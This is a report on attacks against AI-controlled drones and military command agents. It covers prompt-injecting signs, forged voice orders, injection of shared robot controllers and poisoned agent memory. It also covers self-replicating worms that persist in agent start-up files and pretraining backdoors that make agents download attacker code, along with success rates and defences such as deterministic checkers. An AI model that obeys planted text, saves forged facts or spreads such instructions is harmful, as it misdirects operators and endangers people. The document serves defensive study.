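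The word "obey" fits only some of these results. The driving sign gives an order, the landing sign makes a false claim, and the police marking is a false label that might also fool a human observer. The landing result is harder to excuse because the people on the roof are visible in the same picture as the sign. In the robotic test, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but the model gave them too little weight and treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

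The effect also persisted under some realistic disturbances. In a simulated flight with changing height, angle and light, the drone always chose the clear roof without a sign and went to the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs with one. With artificial rain added to the images, success rates in the two drone tasks remained between 62.5 and 80.1 per cent. A computed pattern with no readable words, covering 5.5 per cent of the image, had a success rate of only 10 per cent in the landing task. This comparison is rough because the researchers tested the pattern on a different model.

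### Why a drone cannot ignore all text

Removing all text from an image would block hostile instructions on signs, but it would also remove genuine warnings such as "road closed". In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem "trust boundary confusion". Genuine warnings and hostile instructions both arrive as pixels, with nothing to show who put them there.

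In April 2026 researchers published tests of seven models acting as agents. Each agent had an instruction from its user and a picture containing helpful or misleading text. The researchers compared the agent's plan with the user's goal and the goal in the picture. Most of the models could read the text well, but that did not ensure they used it sensibly. With no defence, GPT-4o followed helpful text 65 per cent of the time and misleading text 8 per cent of the time. GPT-5 almost always ignored both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading text (11.5 per cent) slightly more often than helpful text (9.3 per cent).

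These rates are far below those in *CHAI*, and different set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Burbano and colleagues mostly asked the model what to do or what it saw, so the sign was the only explicit suggestion. Chang and colleagues gave the agent a definite order that conflicted with the text, and they did not tailor their basic text to each model. Giving a drone a precise task may therefore be safer than telling it to use its judgement. Most of Chang and colleagues' detailed figures come from an agent that edits images, where a helpful text is typically a copyright warning, so they are weak evidence about vehicles.

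The study's defence uses three model calls. An observer writes down all the text and symbols in the picture without acting on them. A judge compares them with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the setting, and rates them as helpful or misleading. The acting model follows or disregards the text according to that rating.

With GPT-4o as the image-editing agent, the defence limited the success rate of misleading text to between 0.7 and 5.3 per cent across seven styles of attack, while the agent still followed helpful text 81 to 100 per cent of the time. A filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both figures to zero. Results for other models were mostly similar, though one based on DeepSeek followed only 38 per cent of helpful texts. The researchers also edited street scenes for a driving agent. Without the defence, it followed a billboard's instruction to turn right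 and drove past a "road closed" sign. With the defence, it responded correctly to both. It also rejected a copy of the *CHAI* landing sign because there were people on the roof. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the defence works in such scenes.

Three calls take longer than one, which matters in a moving vehicle. The judge also has to read the attacker's words as transcribed by the observer, and the researchers found that text falsely reporting the task as complete was still a threat in that form.

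The study barely addresses believable false warnings, which are a problem on the battlefield. Its misleading texts were mostly irrelevant to the task or plainly harmful, which a judge can detect. Armies, however, also put mine warnings around fields that contain no mines. These signs use the same words as genuine ones, are relevant to the task, and seem prudent to heed. Under this design, a sign rated helpful replaces the user's instruction, so a false warning could send a ground vehicle down the road where the enemy is waiting. To detect the deception, the judge would need outside information, such as the engineers' own map of minefields, because reading the sign better would not reveal it. A cautious designer could also let a sign stop a vehicle but never choose its new route. The enemy could then still halt vehicles with false signs, but this would usually be less harmful than an ambush.

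### Distance, angle and unknown questions

The brigade's enemy does not know what the officer will ask, but can make a good guess from the scene. If a drone is over a bridge, the officer will probably ask about vehicles. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) models an attacker who knows only the type of place and chooses text that should work across the questions people are likely to ask there.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who could not see the user's question or access the system, and who knew little more than its name. Their signs succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time on a real ground vehicle, depending on the model. The simulated tests counted any answer containing the target word as a success, even if it could have been just quoting the sign, so the simulated success rates may be somewhat high.

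The sign worked 81 to 99 per cent of the time when it was one metre from the vehicle, but only 5 to 36 per cent of the time at five metres. It worked 3 to 31 per cent of the time when seen from 60 degrees to the side. In simulation, a sign that filled only 3 per cent of the picture worked in 0 to 38 per cent of cases.

That last figure allows a rough calculation for a drone. Suppose its camera points straight down and takes a square picture with a 60-degree field of view. From height *h* the picture covers a square of ground with sides of 2*h* tan 30°, or about 1.15*h*. A square sign that fills 3 per cent of the picture then has sides of

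√0.03 × 1.15*h* ≈ 0.2*h*

From 100 metres up, the sign would have to be 20 metres across just to look as large as it did when most of the attacks failed, and even a hurried analyst would notice a sign that size.

Altitude is a good defence for a system that reads whole pictures, but zooming in or cropping removes much of this protection. The landing software of Ortiz and colleagues crops the picture to each roof before the model receives it, so a sign that is tiny in the full picture may fill much of the cropped one. Resolution then limits how small a readable sign can be. In one of the simulated settings of Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a letter ten pixels tall would be 56 centimetres high, which fits on most roofs.

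Both sign studies used models from about 2024. Chang and colleagues found that models with better perception tended to respond more to both helpful and misleading text, so newer models might read hostile signs from further away, though they might also be better trained not to follow them. An army would have to test the model it flies, with its own cameras and at its operating heights. The reports from Ukraine describe drones fooled by shapes and surfaces, not by written orders, perhaps because the recognition software on most of them outputs labels and cannot read text.

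### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps most when it measures something the enemy has not altered. Dazzle paint changes how a lorry looks but not the heat of its engine, so a thermal camera still finds it, as Libertad Digital points out. A cardboard tank fools a camera more easily than a radar that expects metal. If a decoy has to fool both a camera and a thermal camera, its chance of success is

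P(both fooled) = P(camera fooled) × P(thermal fooled, given that the camera is fooled)

If a decoy has a 20 per cent chance of fooling a visual camera and the same chance of fooling a thermal camera, it has a 4 per cent chance of fooling both, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. But the chance of fooling the thermal camera depends on how the enemy built the decoy. Chinese manufacturers advertise inflatables that imitate the heat and radio signatures of real equipment, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). If such a decoy performs as advertised, it will fool the thermal camera almost every time, and the camera adds almost nothing. The claim comes from sales material, so the real products may be worse.

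The rule for combining sensors also matters, because decoys cause false detections while disguise patterns cause missed ones. Suppose a decoy fools each of two independent sensors 20 per cent of the time, and a disguise hides a real lorry from each sensor 20 per cent of the time. Software that reports a lorry only when both sensors detect one accepts 4 per cent of decoys but misses 36 per cent of disguised lorries. If one detection is enough, it misses only 4 per cent of disguised lorries but accepts 36 per cent of decoys. A headquarters could act on a single detection when deciding where to look, and require both sensors to agree before a strike.

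Sensors that appear independent may share a weak point. The depth estimate in the landing software comes from the same camera as the picture. Several sensors on one drone usually rely on the same satellite-navigation receiver, and an enemy can transmit fake signals that make it calculate the wrong position. The camera and the thermal camera would then both show a real lorry, but the software would record both sightings at the wrong location. A ground radar or a second drone outside the area of the fake signals could reveal the error.

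Extra data also does little good if one vision-language model weighs all of it and a sign can change the model's decision. In the robotic test, GPT-4o noted the obstacle but went ahead anyway, and it might have done the same with a thermal image of that obstacle. It is safer to compare the data in ordinary software that does not follow instructions on signs, such as a range-finder that blocks forward movement when something is too close. Such software cannot settle every question, since a range-finder cannot tell whether a car belongs to the police.

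Every check also takes flying time and attention. El Español reports that decoys are meant to make Ukraine put intelligence effort into verifying each target and, ultimately, waste precision weapons. An inflatable jet has therefore partly served its purpose once the brigade sends a second drone to look at it, even if the staff then correctly identify it as a decoy.

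## From a spoken order to a moving drone

So far the officer has typed every order. A commander in a moving vehicle, or one directing thirty drones, would rather speak, and the Pentagon is running a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns speech into tasks for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Speech adds a step at which the words of an order can change, and using a group of vehicles adds a step at which software chooses which one goes.

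### Where the order can change

Suppose the officer says, "Send a drone to watch the bridge until eleven, and keep it on our side of the river."

A speech recognition model first converts the sound into text. It can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", as people do, which is why soldiers read numbers over the radio one digit at a time. Recognition software can usually estimate how likely each word is to be correct. If the designer has it pass on only the text, the language model receives no indication that a word such as "eleven" was doubtful.

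The recogniser also transcribes any voice that reaches it. In 2023 Microsoft researchers imitated a speaker from a three-second recording, and an enemy who intercepts radio traffic can collect much more than that. The enemy could then send the forged voice over an unencrypted channel or a captured radio. This is more realistic than using ultrasound that people cannot hear, which researchers at Zhejiang University used in 2017 to control ordinary voice assistants, but only from within about two metres, too close to be much use against a headquarters. Comparing the voice with a stored sample is a weak defence, because a good imitation may pass. In an older military method, the listener issues a challenge and the caller answers from a code table that changes regularly. A login or a physical token can similarly verify the user of a voice interface, so forgery is one of the easier problems to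 solve here.

The LLM then interprets the text. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* quotes one of the Pentagon's sample orders, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where a USV is an unmanned surface vessel. Software has to determine whether "all" includes a pod that is refuelling, whether each pod moves five kilometres or they all gather at one point, and whether "east" is true or magnetic. Where true and magnetic east differ by 10 degrees, that choice moves the destination by about 0.87 kilometres. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* gives a shorter command, "left", which could mean the commander's left or the vehicle's.

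The assistant may search the map and recent reports to work out which bridge the officer means. That search can bring the captured folder into its context, where a planted order can influence the plan. The model writes the plan in a fixed format, with separate fields for details such as place and time, and ordinary software checks those fields against set limits.

The orchestrator then allocates the work. A common method gives each pairing of a vehicle *i* with a task *j* a cost *c*ᵢⱼ, based on distance, battery charge and danger along the route. It chooses the pairings that

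minimise Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

where *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle *i* gets task *j* and 0 if it does not. This needs no LLM, so a planted sentence cannot give it orders. The costs, however, come from the shared database. A false report of an anti-aircraft gun could make the route of the drone with the thermal camera look too dangerous, and the orchestrator would send one without.

An attack on a drone's sensors can make the autopilot carry out a valid order in the wrong place. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for LLM-based drone agents, sorts attacks into seven layers, from the physical sensors to the model's reasoning. Sensor attacks include fake satellite-navigation signals that shift the drone's estimated position, and interference with motion sensors that makes the drone slowly tilt. These attacks don't change the order, so checking its wording can't detect them.

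### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon opened its contest on 13 January 2026 and gave companies until 25 January to apply. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine actions. The unit runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which belongs to US Special Operations Command. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted people to command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. NextGenDefense reports that the swarm must also stay within constraints the operator sets.

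Companies compete in rounds and drop out if they fail one. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes five phases over a planned six months. The first involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The contest then moves to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally to "launch to termination". An official said at the outset that the work would directly affect the lethality of these systems, so the contest concerns weapons as well as reconnaissance.

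The Pentagon has not named the competitors. Most public information about them comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relies on unnamed people and on documents its reporters reviewed.

The best-documented bid comes from Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles. It would supply the swarm interface and some of the digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones. OpenAI's model would handle "Mission Control", turning spoken orders into digital instructions. OpenAI submitted no bid of its own, and its spokesperson called its involvement cursory. Two partners chose its open-source model for their bids. OpenAI would not provide its most advanced models, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in a Bloomberg article that the Los Angeles Times carried.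 An open model is convenient for a closed military network, but an enemy can also obtain the model and use it to rehearse attacks.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also won a place, and people familiar with the plans expected them to work on the entire project. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed an open letter in 2015 warning against autonomous weapons. UAS Vision reports that Palantir is also competing.

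Anthropic bid in a drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, the company proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, but not for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. It reportedly thought this respected its limits because a person could monitor and stop the drones. It also proposed a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why.

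Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but gave it up on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on projects that suited its models, and did not answer questions about the review. The records show that Google withdrew after the review, but they do not prove that it withdrew for ethical reasons.

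The contest has outlasted its planned six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November without naming any winners, and that it will publish the results when the contest ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. The published criteria do not include resistance to hostile input, though the evaluators may test it privately.

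Max Strasiser, the programme's spokesman in November, is also operating chief of Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September to speed the adoption of military robots. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Strasiser and his colleague Owen West promised that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. A competition would leave out a large part of combat if no opponent planted false orders.

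### What "translation only" leaves to the model

People familiar with the Applied Intuition bid said OpenAI's model would only translate, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Some defence officials, alarmed by the idea of chatbots in weapons platforms, also want to limit generative AI to translation.

Limiting the model to translating orders is useful because a translator has no authority to decide that something should be attacked. If nobody gives an order, there should be nothing to translate. The limit also prevents many attacks if the designer applies it strictly. If the model reads only the spoken order and fixed lists of vehicles and places, its context contains no retrieved data, and an enemy outside the network has to forge the order or corrupt the lists.

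Limiting the model to translating a commander's orders removes its authority over targeting, but its translation still strongly influences where, when and under what restrictions force is used. In the contest's later phases, for example, a commander might order drones to strike a truck near a bridge after a bus has passed. The model has to identify the truck, the bridge and the condition. If it leaves out the condition, the drones may attack too early, even though a person chose the target.

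Strict translation also fits poorly with Donovan's aim. Software can translate "Go to these coordinates", but "Keep the enemy from crossing unseen" describes an effect, and somebody must choose the vehicles, positions and times to achieve it. If the LLM chooses them, it is planning rather than translating. If it has to know which truck the commander means, it needs current tracks and reports, which bring the enemy's material back into its context.

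The bids also differ in scope. Anthropic's included coordination of the fleet, and SpaceX and xAI's covers everything. Even in the Applied Intuition document, a graphic shows OpenAI's software in a box marked "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machine.

### Injection experiments on robots and drones

Unlike an attack on a chat assistant, an attack on an LLM-controlled robot works only if the model's output becomes a command the robot can carry out. Researchers had attacked single LLM-controlled robots by 2024, and more recent work covers groups of robots.

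In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked simulated household robots that share a controller. At each step, the controller uses an LLM three times: to divide the job into subtasks, to choose an action for every robot, and to judge what is finished. The robots had to put food or tableware in a fridge, or slice food. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or to complete a sequence of four actions that ended with shutting a knife in a microwave.

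The attacker knew the robots' names and surroundings but not the system prompt. The hostile text was either in the task itself or among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. The researchers tried five wordings: a plain order, a fake system override, a false safety notice, a corrupted version of the real task, and a command in the robot's own format. They ran each attack five times, with up to 30 steps per run, and the tasks ten times without an attack for comparison.

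Injection made the robots take hostile actions and complete less of their work. It also affected robots with unaltered inputs, because one model call chose the actions for the whole group. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it. This matters for orchestrators because a single call for thirty drones would take less computing than thirty calls.

Some of the damage was permanent. The mug was both a target and needed for one of the jobs, so once a robot broke it, the group could never finish that job, even if it went back to work. A diverted drone likewise cannot recover the battery charge it has used.

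The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with no filters. The researchers also inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as an upper bound. Five runs per attack are too few to distinguish a success rate of 20 per cent from one of 60 per cent, so the finding about shared calls matters more than any single rate.

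An attacker can also falsify the model's information about the robot's surroundings. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary injected text can alter a robot's plan and still fail as an attack, because it does not match the format the system uses to describe its environment or cannot pass later constraints on execution. The study therefore examines false descriptions of the environment's state. For a drone, such a description might be "bridge 14 blocked, use alternate crossing", which contains a false fact in the form the planner expects.

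False status reports can mislead a model even when no enemy is involved. Ramos Silva and Burke ran more than 1,000 simulated flights with DroneServer, their relay between an LLM and the autopilot. Eight of eleven models completed at least 90 per cent of six flying missions. On physical quadcopters, models from five companies flew a new mission successfully in all ten attempts. But when a model supervised a long mission, six of nine scored trials failed. The researchers traced failures on multi-step missions partly to their own software, which reported on the whole mission when it had information about only one leg, and the models acted on those reports. An enemy who planted a false report could mislead a model in the same way.

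Format checks stop few of these attacks. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test of 675 tool calls from five LLMs, in which a basic format check rejected none of 138 attempts to exceed the caller's permissions and only 1 per cent of prompt-injection attempts. A stricter check, which also specified what each caller could do and the permitted range of each value, rejected all of the attempts to exceed permissions and 78 per cent of the injection attempts. The test devices were small controllers, so the rates may differ for drones.

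*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports similar results in industry, where LLMs fill in documents such as customs classifications and maintenance records. Injection succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials. Attacks that broke the document's format succeeded 61 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, while those that falsified its contents succeeded 74 to 97 per cent of the time. A drone tasking is also a form with fields, and a format check is less likely to detect false contents than a broken format.

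### Structured command languages

Armies use fixed formats to avoid ambiguity in messages such as requests for air strikes. A controller who calls in an air strike for American or NATO forces usually gives the details in nine lines in a set order, so the pilot notices if one is missing. The pilot reads back the critical lines, including the target's location, which catches many mishearings.

The battle management languages that Freestone discusses extend this to software. In 2006 the researchers Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb published a grammar in which an order consists of a task verb, the unit giving the order, the unit receiving it, and the place, time and purpose, with a label so that later orders can refer to it. A version of the officer's order might look like this:

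```
task:    observe
from:    brigade headquarters
to:      drone 3
where:   bridge 14
start:   09:20
end:     11:00
limit:   near bank only
purpose: report vehicles crossing
```

A program can read this in only one way. It can also reject an order that has no end time, whereas an LLM might fill in a plausible one. But people must learn the format and think of everything it requires, which is hard under fire. This is why the Pentagon wants plain language.

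An LLM that translates speech into such a format offers some of both. But when the speech is ambiguous, the model may choose bridge 14 over bridge 15, and the finished order won't show that there was any doubt. Designers can borrow the pilot's read-back by having ordinary software turn the finished fields into a sentence, using a fixed template, and play it to the officer. The LLM should not write that sentence, because a hijacked model could describe the order the officer gave while sending a different one.

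Research on this arrangement predates the contest. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes studies in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory agent, which assigns roles and tasks to a team of underwater vehicles. When the guidance is more general, the agent has to fill in more details, so a read-back of those details is more useful.

### A command checker at the bridge

A deterministic checker is ordinary software that applies fixed rules to each task, so the same task under the same conditions always gets the same result. It does not read the captured folder or the officer's words, and a persuasive sentence has no effect on it. For a task with vehicle *v*, effect *e*, route *r* and time window *w*, the basic rule is

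accept if *v* ∈ *V*, *e* ∈ *E*, *r* ⊆ *A* and *w* ⊆ *W*

where *V*, *E*, *A* and *W* are the permitted vehicles, effects, area and hours. The whole route has to lie inside the area, since a drone can reach a permitted destination by flying over a forbidden place.

Before the shift, the brigade's staff set limits that allow two drones to observe the near bank between a ford and the bridge. The table compares two tasks that hostile text might cause the assistant to produce after the officer asks for a look at the bridge.

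| Field | Limits | Task to the crossroads | Task to the ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | drone 3 or 4 | drone 3 | drone 3 |
| Effect | observe | observe | observe |
| Area | near bank, ford to bridge | crossroads on far bank | near bank at the ford, 2 km upstream |
| Height | 80 to 300 m | 120 m | 120 m |
| Time | 09:00 to 12:00 | 09:20 to 11:00 | 09:20 to 11:00 |
| Result | | rejected | accepted |

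The checker rejects the crossroads because it lies outside the permitted area. It accepts the ford because every field is valid, so the drone watches an empty ford all morning while the enemy drives over the bridge. The checker cannot detect the substitution because it has no record of what the officer wanted.

The checker handles accidental errors in much the same way. In a six-figure grid reference, a wrong first digit in either half moves the point by at least 10 kilometres, and a checker set to a small area will reject it. A wrong third digit moves the point by 100 to 900 metres, which may be enough to reach the next bridge, but the point will often still be within bounds. The checker does little to protect limits that the officer speaks. If the model turns "until eleven" into 11:30, the checker accepts it because the staff allowed flights until noon.

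The checker is still strong within its rules. If the list of effects contains only "observe", no planted text can produce a strike through this route. DroneServer's independent geofence kept every aircraft inside the boundary in 110 simulated trials where the task would have broken it. Such a check adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Ramos Silva and Burke cite another command gateway that handled 99 per cent of requests within 5.1 milliseconds, far less time than an LLM takes to answer. But a geofence depends on knowing where the drone is, so fake navigation signals can defeat it unless it has another source of position.

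When the checker returns a refusal to an agent, the agent may try again with other values. A hijacked agent could move from the crossroads to the ford this way, by trying tasks until the checker accepts one. The checker could instead block further attempts after a refusal and alert the staff, who would learn that something had tried to send their drone across the river.

The staff could also stop the model from choosing the destination. The officer would tap the bridge on a map, software would copy its position directly into the task, and the checker would reject any task with a different destination. This would prevent the substitution but bring back some of the clicking that Donovan wanted to avoid. It would not protect against a forged schedule that persuades the officer that the enemy will use the ford, because the officer would then tap the ford.

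## Attacks that persist and spread: stored memory, linked agents and poisoned training data

If the officer grows suspicious of the captured schedule and deletes it from the collection, a simple assistant keeps no trace of it, because each conversation starts with an empty context. But many newer agents keep notes between sessions and read what other agents have written, so the schedule's contents may survive in places the officer never checks. An enemy could also have poisoned the model's training data long before the brigade received the model.

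### Statements saved to memory

An agent's memory is a store of notes that software adds to its context in later sessions. An agent that scans intelligence continuously, as the Pentagon plans for Agent Network, probably needs one because its context cannot hold weeks of reports. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the update after session *t* as

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

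where *M* is the memory, *U* is whatever the software does to update it, and *τ*ₜ is the record of the session, including the documents the agent read. Hostile text in *τ*ₜ can therefore enter *M*ₜ, and software can retrieve it in any later session.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways untrusted input can enter an agent's memory. A document may tell the agent to remember something, or the system prompt may tell it to save anything useful. Software may summarise a long session when the context fills up, and some agents turn a finished job into a reusable procedure. Only the first way needs an explicit command from the enemy. If the brigade's agent has a general instruction to save useful facts, it might note that enemy columns use the ford before dawn because the forged schedule makes this look like good intelligence. Current systems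 have no robust way to track where a note came from, so by the next shift it may look like the brigade's own knowledge.

To succeed, the attack has to get a false memory saved, retrieved and used. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage on six models. They hid a reusable attack text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, in 700 combinations of document and false memory. The attacker could not see the memory or take part in later conversations. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent. In later sessions on a related subject, software retrieved the false memory for GPT-5.5 96 per cent of the time, and the model then acted on it 79 per cent of the time. If the stages were independent, the whole attack would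 succeed with probability

0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69

The researchers' combined rates for such actions ranged from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent across the six models. On unrelated subjects the rates were at most 5 per cent, so an enemy again has to guess what the staff will ask about.

The design of the memory software explains some of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. They also tried attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had chosen attacks that had already worked, so this result confirms that the problem exists in real products but does not measure how common it is.

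Yang and colleagues tested how a single hostile passage affected an AI agent over series of 3 to 35 office tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15 to 46 per cent of runs. After the researchers refined the passage for each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 per cent. With one system, Mem0, the refined passage made the agent act immediately in 9.7 per cent of runs, but in a later session in 39.8 per cent. A security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of these failures.

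Existing memories give an agent some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes an earlier attack's success rates of over 95 per cent largely to idealised conditions. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the hostile passage affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and none with a system called Letta. However, at the 5.3 per cent rate, 45 per cent of runs were still affected at least once. An enemy can also plant more than one item. *SMSR* (2026) describes an attack in which 10 planted entries in a store of 110 made up 48 per cent of what the agent retrieved.

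Injection filters miss many false memories for the same reason that they miss the forged schedule. Dash and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese company Huawei, tested four filters. The best detected 84 per cent of attacks with visible warning signs, such as commands, and 43 per cent of those without. A stricter policy on what to save helped more. Of two open-source agents running the same model, OpenClaw saved 8 per cent of the plain false facts, while Hermes, which saves much more freely, saved 65 per cent. OpenClaw presumably also saves fewer true facts.

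Companies already try this on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to tell AI assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or something similar. The companies were legitimate businesses trying to promote themselves, and Microsoft does not report how many attempts worked. An army would have a stronger motive and could use the same method.

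### Instructions that pass between agents

In a headquarters with several agents, one might translate the captured folder, another summarise the translation, and a third plan drone flights from the summary. An order planted in the folder reaches the planner only if both earlier agents pass it on. Attackers can make this more likely with a self-replicating prompt, which instructs each model to copy the prompt into its output.

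In 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. An assistant stored a hostile message, retrieved it while drafting another email, and copied it into the draft along with private information. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. The experiment showed that such a worm is possible, but nobody had observed Morris II spreading on public email systems.

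Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents that did different jobs, such as reading documents, querying a database and writing code. Only the first agent read the hostile document. When each agent received only part of the message history, an ordinary injected instruction had difficulty getting past the second agent, but a self-replicating one could spread further. The self-replicating instruction's success rate was still about 20 per cent lower than when all agents shared the full history, because the chain broke if any agent failed to copy it.

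The same researchers simulated a town where agents met in random pairs. From one infected agent, the hostile prompt spread to all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 turns, and to all 20 in a larger town in 6.3. The agents retrieved memories partly by an importance score, which the prompt manipulated. Without that manipulation, the infection soon died out.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test, which used unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent persuaded others to write its instructions into their own start-up files. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. A trial counted as a success if the new agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. In all 90 persistence tests, the instructions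 survived five restarts. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still spread it, so checking only for harmful actions would not have stopped the worm.

In chains of up to five transfers, the worm averaged 4.8 transfers when it spread through add-on packages. It averaged 3.0 when agents had to write out the instructions themselves, because the wording became vaguer each time. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that also spreads between different agent programs through stored files.

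Whether an infection grows depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches. If it contacts *k* agents per cycle and infects each with probability *p*, the expected number of new infections is

*R*₀ = *kp*

An outbreak tends to grow if *R*₀ is above 1. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts, which gives an *R*₀ of 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least resistant. In a military network, the designer can choose the number of contacts, *k*. With two contacts, the values fall to 0.8 and 1.7, so the outbreak would probably die out with the most resistant model but still grow with the least resistant.

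A military network also differs from these test systems because its agents have fixed jobs and should not be able to install add-ons from a public marketplace, which was the worm's most successful route. The agents can also exchange structured records instead of free text. If the summarising agent is allowed to send only a vehicle type, a position and a time, the record has no field that can hold a planted sentence. A false position can still pass through, and once several agents repeat it, it may look independently confirmed.

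Military networks, like the most vulnerable test systems, rely on an orchestrator that receives reports from many agents and assigns them work. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested an orchestrator with five specialist agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024, and the researchers report the worst of three results for each attack, so current rates may be lower. Digital signatures, combined with a record of every agent that contributed to a message, cut the rate to 2.8 per cent. That figure seems optimistic for a military network, because a signature shows which agent sent a message, but an agent misled by a captured document can still sign its output with a valid key.

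### Backdoors planted before delivery

A backdoor is trained behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to poison.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model of each size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, according to a summary with the same title by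 Davies and Gal (2025). The poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. In the largest dataset, of 260 billion tokens, that is about 416,000 tokens in total (roughly 1,700 per document), which one person could write.

The backdoor was harmless. It made the model produce gibberish when the word "sudo" appeared, ExecutiveGov reports. Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A headquarters would notice gibberish immediately, and the experiment did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to misdirect a drone. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading models.

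A year later, researchers at Anthropic and several universities planted a more dangerous backdoor (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program.

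One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might include in an ordinary request. The table shows how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, using the more effective style of poisoned document.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
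|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates look high. An attack that works 8 per cent of the time on a single attempt would work at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93 per cent of the time. Success rates rose with model size, but three small models are too few to predict the rate for a very large one.

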